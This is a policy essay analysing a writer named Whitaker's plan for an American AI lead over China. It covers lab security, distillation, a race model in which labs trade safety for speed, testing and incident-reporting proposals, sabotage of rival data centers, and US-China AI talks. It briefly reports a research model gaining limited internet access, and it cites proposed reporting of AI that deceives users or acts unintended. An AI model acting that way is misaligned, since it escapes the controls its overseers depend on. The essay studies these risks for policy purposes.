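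Whitaker proposes a bargain in which AI labs get easier permits for power plants and data centers and take security seriously in return. The bargain is meant to keep training in the United States. He worries that if a lab trains a model in the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, the US government can't control whether the weights end up in China. He thinks the bargain needs only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to a lesser extent Meta and the French company Mistral, because few others work on the core algorithms.

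His energy plan includes solar, wind and nuclear power, but he counts on shale for speed. He would keep fracking legal and, where possible, spare projects from lengthy environmental reviews. As evidence that supply can grow fast enough, he cites American petroleum production, which rose 7.9% a year from 2009 to 2019. At that rate, electricity output would grow by a quarter in about three years, enough to meet his forecast for 2030. But American power stations burn very little oil. The relevant fuel is natural gas, and a gas plant also needs turbines and a connection to the grid.

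In May 2025, the Trump administration made deals to supply the Gulf with advanced chips. TBPN Digest's *Tim Fist on the Nvidia China H20 chip saga* (2025), a summary of a talk-show interview, reports that Fist cautiously supported the strategy of tying big spenders to American technology. But he thought the safeguards were weak, because buyers could resell the chips to China or rent them out. He also doubted that G42, an Emirati technology group due to receive some of the chips, had really cut its ties with China. After Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Commerce Department required G42 to sell its Chinese AI holdings, which it reportedly moved to a fund controlled by the same sovereign wealth fund.

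If that is right, it supports Whitaker's suspicion of Gulf partners. But keeping training in the United States solves only part of the problem. He told the Center for AI Policy that he wanted allied countries to run AI agents on their own servers, which would need copies of the model weights. Those copies could be stolen from any country that hosts them, so his security rules would have to apply abroad as well.

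### Copying a model without breaking in

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing any files. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. NIST SP 800-171 doesn't protect against this, because the lab sells the answers. The lab can look for suspicious accounts and limit how much each one asks, but it can't withhold answers from everyone.

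The White House has accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). At a congressional hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, called for an anti-distillation task force and for security standards at frontier labs (Rosen 2026, *Our AI Race with China*). Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Chinese models' ability comes from distillation, since their developers could have achieved many of the same abilities on their own.

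Whitaker doesn't discuss distillation in the *Playbook*. When Kraus mentioned it on the podcast as one reason AI is hard to contain, Whitaker returned to his argument that the first country to reach AGI would set the rules. He did say that labs should not sell hostile governments access to models with military uses. Such a ban would stop a government that signed up openly, but a private company could sign up under another name.

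At the same hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another think tank, put chips ahead of everything else and said Washington must "first hold the line on export controls". Distillation is a good reason to prefer his order. A Chinese company that copies an American model this way still needs chips to train the copy and run it for customers, so chip controls limit what it can do with the answers even when the lab's security has failed.

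## Does racing China make AI more or less safe?

Whitaker agrees with the safety advocates that a close race to AGI would be dangerous, and he wants the US to avoid one by getting far ahead. On the Center for AI Policy podcast, he said a lead would give American developers more time to be thoughtful, whereas two powers racing each other might forget important questions, such as whether they could control what they were building.

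Whitaker argues that the United States will lead by default if its labs are secure, and that this lead gives developers the extra time. He also argues that whoever gets there first can set the rules for everyone else. If another country pursues AI recklessly, he says, the leader can stop it by using cyberattacks to disable its data centers without killing anyone.

Whitaker is less reassuring in the *Playbook*, where he writes that the path to advanced AI is "already becoming the defining arms race of our time." If that's right, the United States is already in the kind of race that its lead was supposed to prevent. He could answer that a race with a clear front-runner is safer than a close one, but that argument depends heavily on the size of the lead.

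### How large is the lead?

By one estimate, the American lead over China was about three months in early December 2026. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to compare the best public models, which are American, with China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model whose weights anyone can download. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity, the skill that matters most for the last step of Whitaker's argument. Neither estimate covers models that companies have not released, so the real lead could be longer or shorter.

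Better security might not lengthen the US lead much. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes how fast knowledge of AI spreads even when a company says little. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Distillation also helps followers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

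Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson offer stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography as counterexamples to their own argument. To match either, a rival needs factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that it can't copy from a paper. This suggests that a lasting American lead would depend more on chips and the machines that make them than on secrets, whereas Whitaker ranks secrets above chips.

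### How much safety can a lead buy?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by skimping on safety. A simplified example with two teams shows the value of a lead.

Suppose an American lab needs 12 months to build AGI, a Chinese lab needs 15, and either would need another six months to make its AGI safe. Without any safety work, disaster is certain, and each month of safety work removes a sixth of that risk. If the Chinese lab skips safety work, the American lab can spend up to three months on it without finishing second. If it uses all three, it completes half the safety work, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With a one-month lead, it could do only a sixth of the work.

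The rival's attitude matters as well as how far behind it is. To overtake an American lab that was doing all six months of safety work, the Chinese lab would have to do less than three months itself and accept a worse than even chance of disaster. It might take that gamble if it thought an American victory was as bad as a disaster. But if it thought a safe American AGI was at least half as good as a safe Chinese one, it would do better to let the Americans finish. The American lab could then do all six months of safety work with the same three-month lead.

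Enmity therefore makes a lead less useful, and *Racing to the Precipice* finds that both enmity and additional teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, it finds that the danger also grows when teams know more about each other, which counts slightly in favor of the secrecy Whitaker wants for American labs. But his view that no responsible policy could let an adversary win comes close to maximum enmity. If both governments believe it, the leader can delay for safety only as long as its lead lasts.

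On Raschka's estimate, American labs have about three months to use for safety work. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Three months would cover about eight pauses of that length. That may be plenty of time to repair a containment system, but nobody knows how long it will take to learn to supervise models that are more capable than the people grading them, the problem the *Playbook* raises.

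Being ahead of China also doesn't protect a cautious American lab from the rivals most likely to overtake it, which are other American labs. While OpenAI waited, Anthropic and Google were free to carry on. To turn the national lead into time for safety, either the government would have to slow all the leading labs at once or the labs would have to agree to slow down together, and Whitaker proposes neither.

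The example may still be too pessimistic about pauses, because it assumes that the Chinese lab's progress doesn't depend on the American one's. If Chinese labs learn from American releases, as they seem to have done with o1, an American pause will slow them down too. AI that does research could also get more safety work done each month. But on the podcast, Kraus worried that AI could compress as much technological change as the world has seen since 1800 into a few years, while other countries were still catching up, and that this would be destabilizing in itself.

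### What would he do with the time?

Whitaker's main proposal for making AI safer at home is to have the labs and the government's AI Safety Institute test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was ten times higher than the European Union's. The tests would check for superhuman persuasion, among other things.

BIS had proposed a reporting rule with the same threshold. As Kraus described it, developers would have to notify BIS of training runs planned for the next six months and answer questions about safety testing. The rule also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

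Incident reporting would follow the example of a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyberattack. AI companies would have to report cases where a system caused or could have caused major harm, acted on its own in ways nobody intended, or deceived its users. These cases would probably include the incident behind OpenAI's pause.

He also wants the AI Safety Institute to standardize and strengthen scaling policies, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out what they will do if a new model causes problems. Critics had complained that these policies didn't define how much risk was acceptable.

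Finally, he would fund research that companies neglect. This includes interpretability, which tries to explain a model's answers from its internal workings, and scalable oversight, which uses methods such as AI assistance to supervise models too complex for people to grade. He would spend at least $100 million on computing for academics, who can't afford frontier research, and expand the program to $1 billion within two years if it worked.

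This is a serious list, but very little on it would make anyone slow down. If a model turned out to be a significant military asset, the government would control its export. If it posed major risks, Whitaker asks for "further planning" on how to deploy it safely, but the lab could begin training the next model in the meantime. A scaling policy can include a promise to stop, but he doesn't say that the government should require one.

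The reporting requirement ended with the change of government. According to Arbel and Tokson, Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of his first acts in office, which removed the instruction behind the BIS rule. A few days later he told officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Whitaker had written that the 10^26 threshold "should be retained," but he had also told policymakers to judge every domestic AI policy by whether it risked the American lead. An administration that followed the second recommendation could use it to justify ignoring the first.

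### Does talk of a race create one?

Arbel and Tokson think it can, because each government sees the other's investment in AI as a sign of aggressive intent and invests more in response, even if both began with defensive motives. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was sprinting toward superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could help start one.

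It is hard to tell how much of the competition comes from such talk. China would have commercial and military reasons to build AI whatever Americans called it, and American labs would still compete for customers. There is better evidence that the idea of a race weakens caution. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who thinks that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. Whitaker hoped a lead would make this kind of attitude unnecessary, but Hegseth holds it while the United States is ahead.

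The two professors also think "race" is the wrong word, because AI competition has no finish line and any advantage will probably be temporary. They don't name Whitaker, and this objection only partly applies to him, since he doesn't expect the lead to last either. They mainly criticize the Trump administration's case for deregulation, whereas he wants mandatory testing of the largest models.

Klaassen and McDonald (2026) don't name Whitaker either. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, they argue that power will come from using AI throughout the economy, and that models close to the frontier are good enough for most of this. China has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more. People there are also more willing to use AI. In a 2025 survey, 72% said they trust it, compared with 32% in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald conclude that Western countries need outside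 testing and worker protections to win the public's trust, so safety would help them compete.

This argument is more convincing about economic growth than about weapons. A port can run well on last year's model, but a network defended by that model may not withstand an attacker using this year's. Whitaker is worried mostly about weapons. Still, if distrust keeps Americans from using AI, a safety rule that delays a model by a month could increase use enough to justify the delay.

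### Disabling rival data centers

Arbel and Tokson argue that the only lasting way to win an AI arms race is to disable the competitor permanently, and that politicians who want to win should admit this. Whitaker is more candid about this than most. He told Kraus that the United States could have remained the only nuclear power by attacking every country that tried to build a bomb, but that this would have been horribly violent. He thinks AI offers a gentler option, because advanced models could find back doors into foreign data centers and stop them from training frontier systems "without any deaths."

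Whitaker's precedent for sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. It isn't encouraging, because Stuxnet was discovered in 2010 and Iran's nuclear ambitions were still a concern 16 years later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump was still talking to Xi about their shared interest in keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Sabotage can delay a determined government, but Whitaker needs it to hold China back until the new rules are in place, and he admits that such efforts might not all work perfectly.

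China also already has nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson note that many of its nuclear systems aren't networked, so even very advanced AI might not be able to disable them. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to get a weapon that could neutralize their defenses, they might attack while they still could. The cyberattack itself might kill nobody, but Whitaker's comparison with nuclear war leaves out how China might respond.

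Others expect both countries to face the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that any country seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals could start with cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb data centers. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter every country from trying.

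If they are right, Whitaker's plan is most dangerous just before it becomes possible, because China then has the strongest reason to strike American data centers. Deterrence also works better if each side knows roughly how far the other's AI has advanced. The better American labs guard their secrets, the more Beijing has to rely on guesses about their progress, which may be wrong.

Whitaker also wants the first countries with AGI to invest in defense by developing vaccines against a wide range of possible bioweapons, and systems similar to Israel's Iron Dome to stop missiles and drones. The vaccines are the better idea because they threaten nobody, while a missile shield could alarm a country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack.

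### Agreements with China

When Kraus asked how the world could avoid a catastrophe over the following decades, Whitaker said it would use much the same tools as today, including diplomacy, insurance and international arbitration, with AGI helping international courts settle disputes. He also wants allied countries to build their own data centers and share in the gains, and complains that climate commitments and other regulations are holding Europe back.

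He proposes no agreement with China on the podcast or in the *Playbook*. The *Playbook* mentions that China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on the risks and opportunities of AI, but does not build on this. He envisions rules that the United States would "dictate" from a position of strength.

The Trump administration wants to win, but it has been more willing to negotiate. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up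 AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement, only that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and on keeping AI under human control. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

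The promise covers only the use of AI in war, so even if both sides keep it, it won't slow the race to train better models. An agreement on training could do more for safety. In the two-lab example, each month the Chinese lab spends on safety gives the American lab a month to do the same without falling behind. But each government would need a way to check the other's training runs, and the incident channel doesn't provide one.

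Arbel and Tokson say international agreements become inconceivable once governments care only about finishing first. Bessent's position is less extreme. In the same interview, he said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. Whitaker could have taken the same view in 2024 and sought an agreement with China without giving up the lead.
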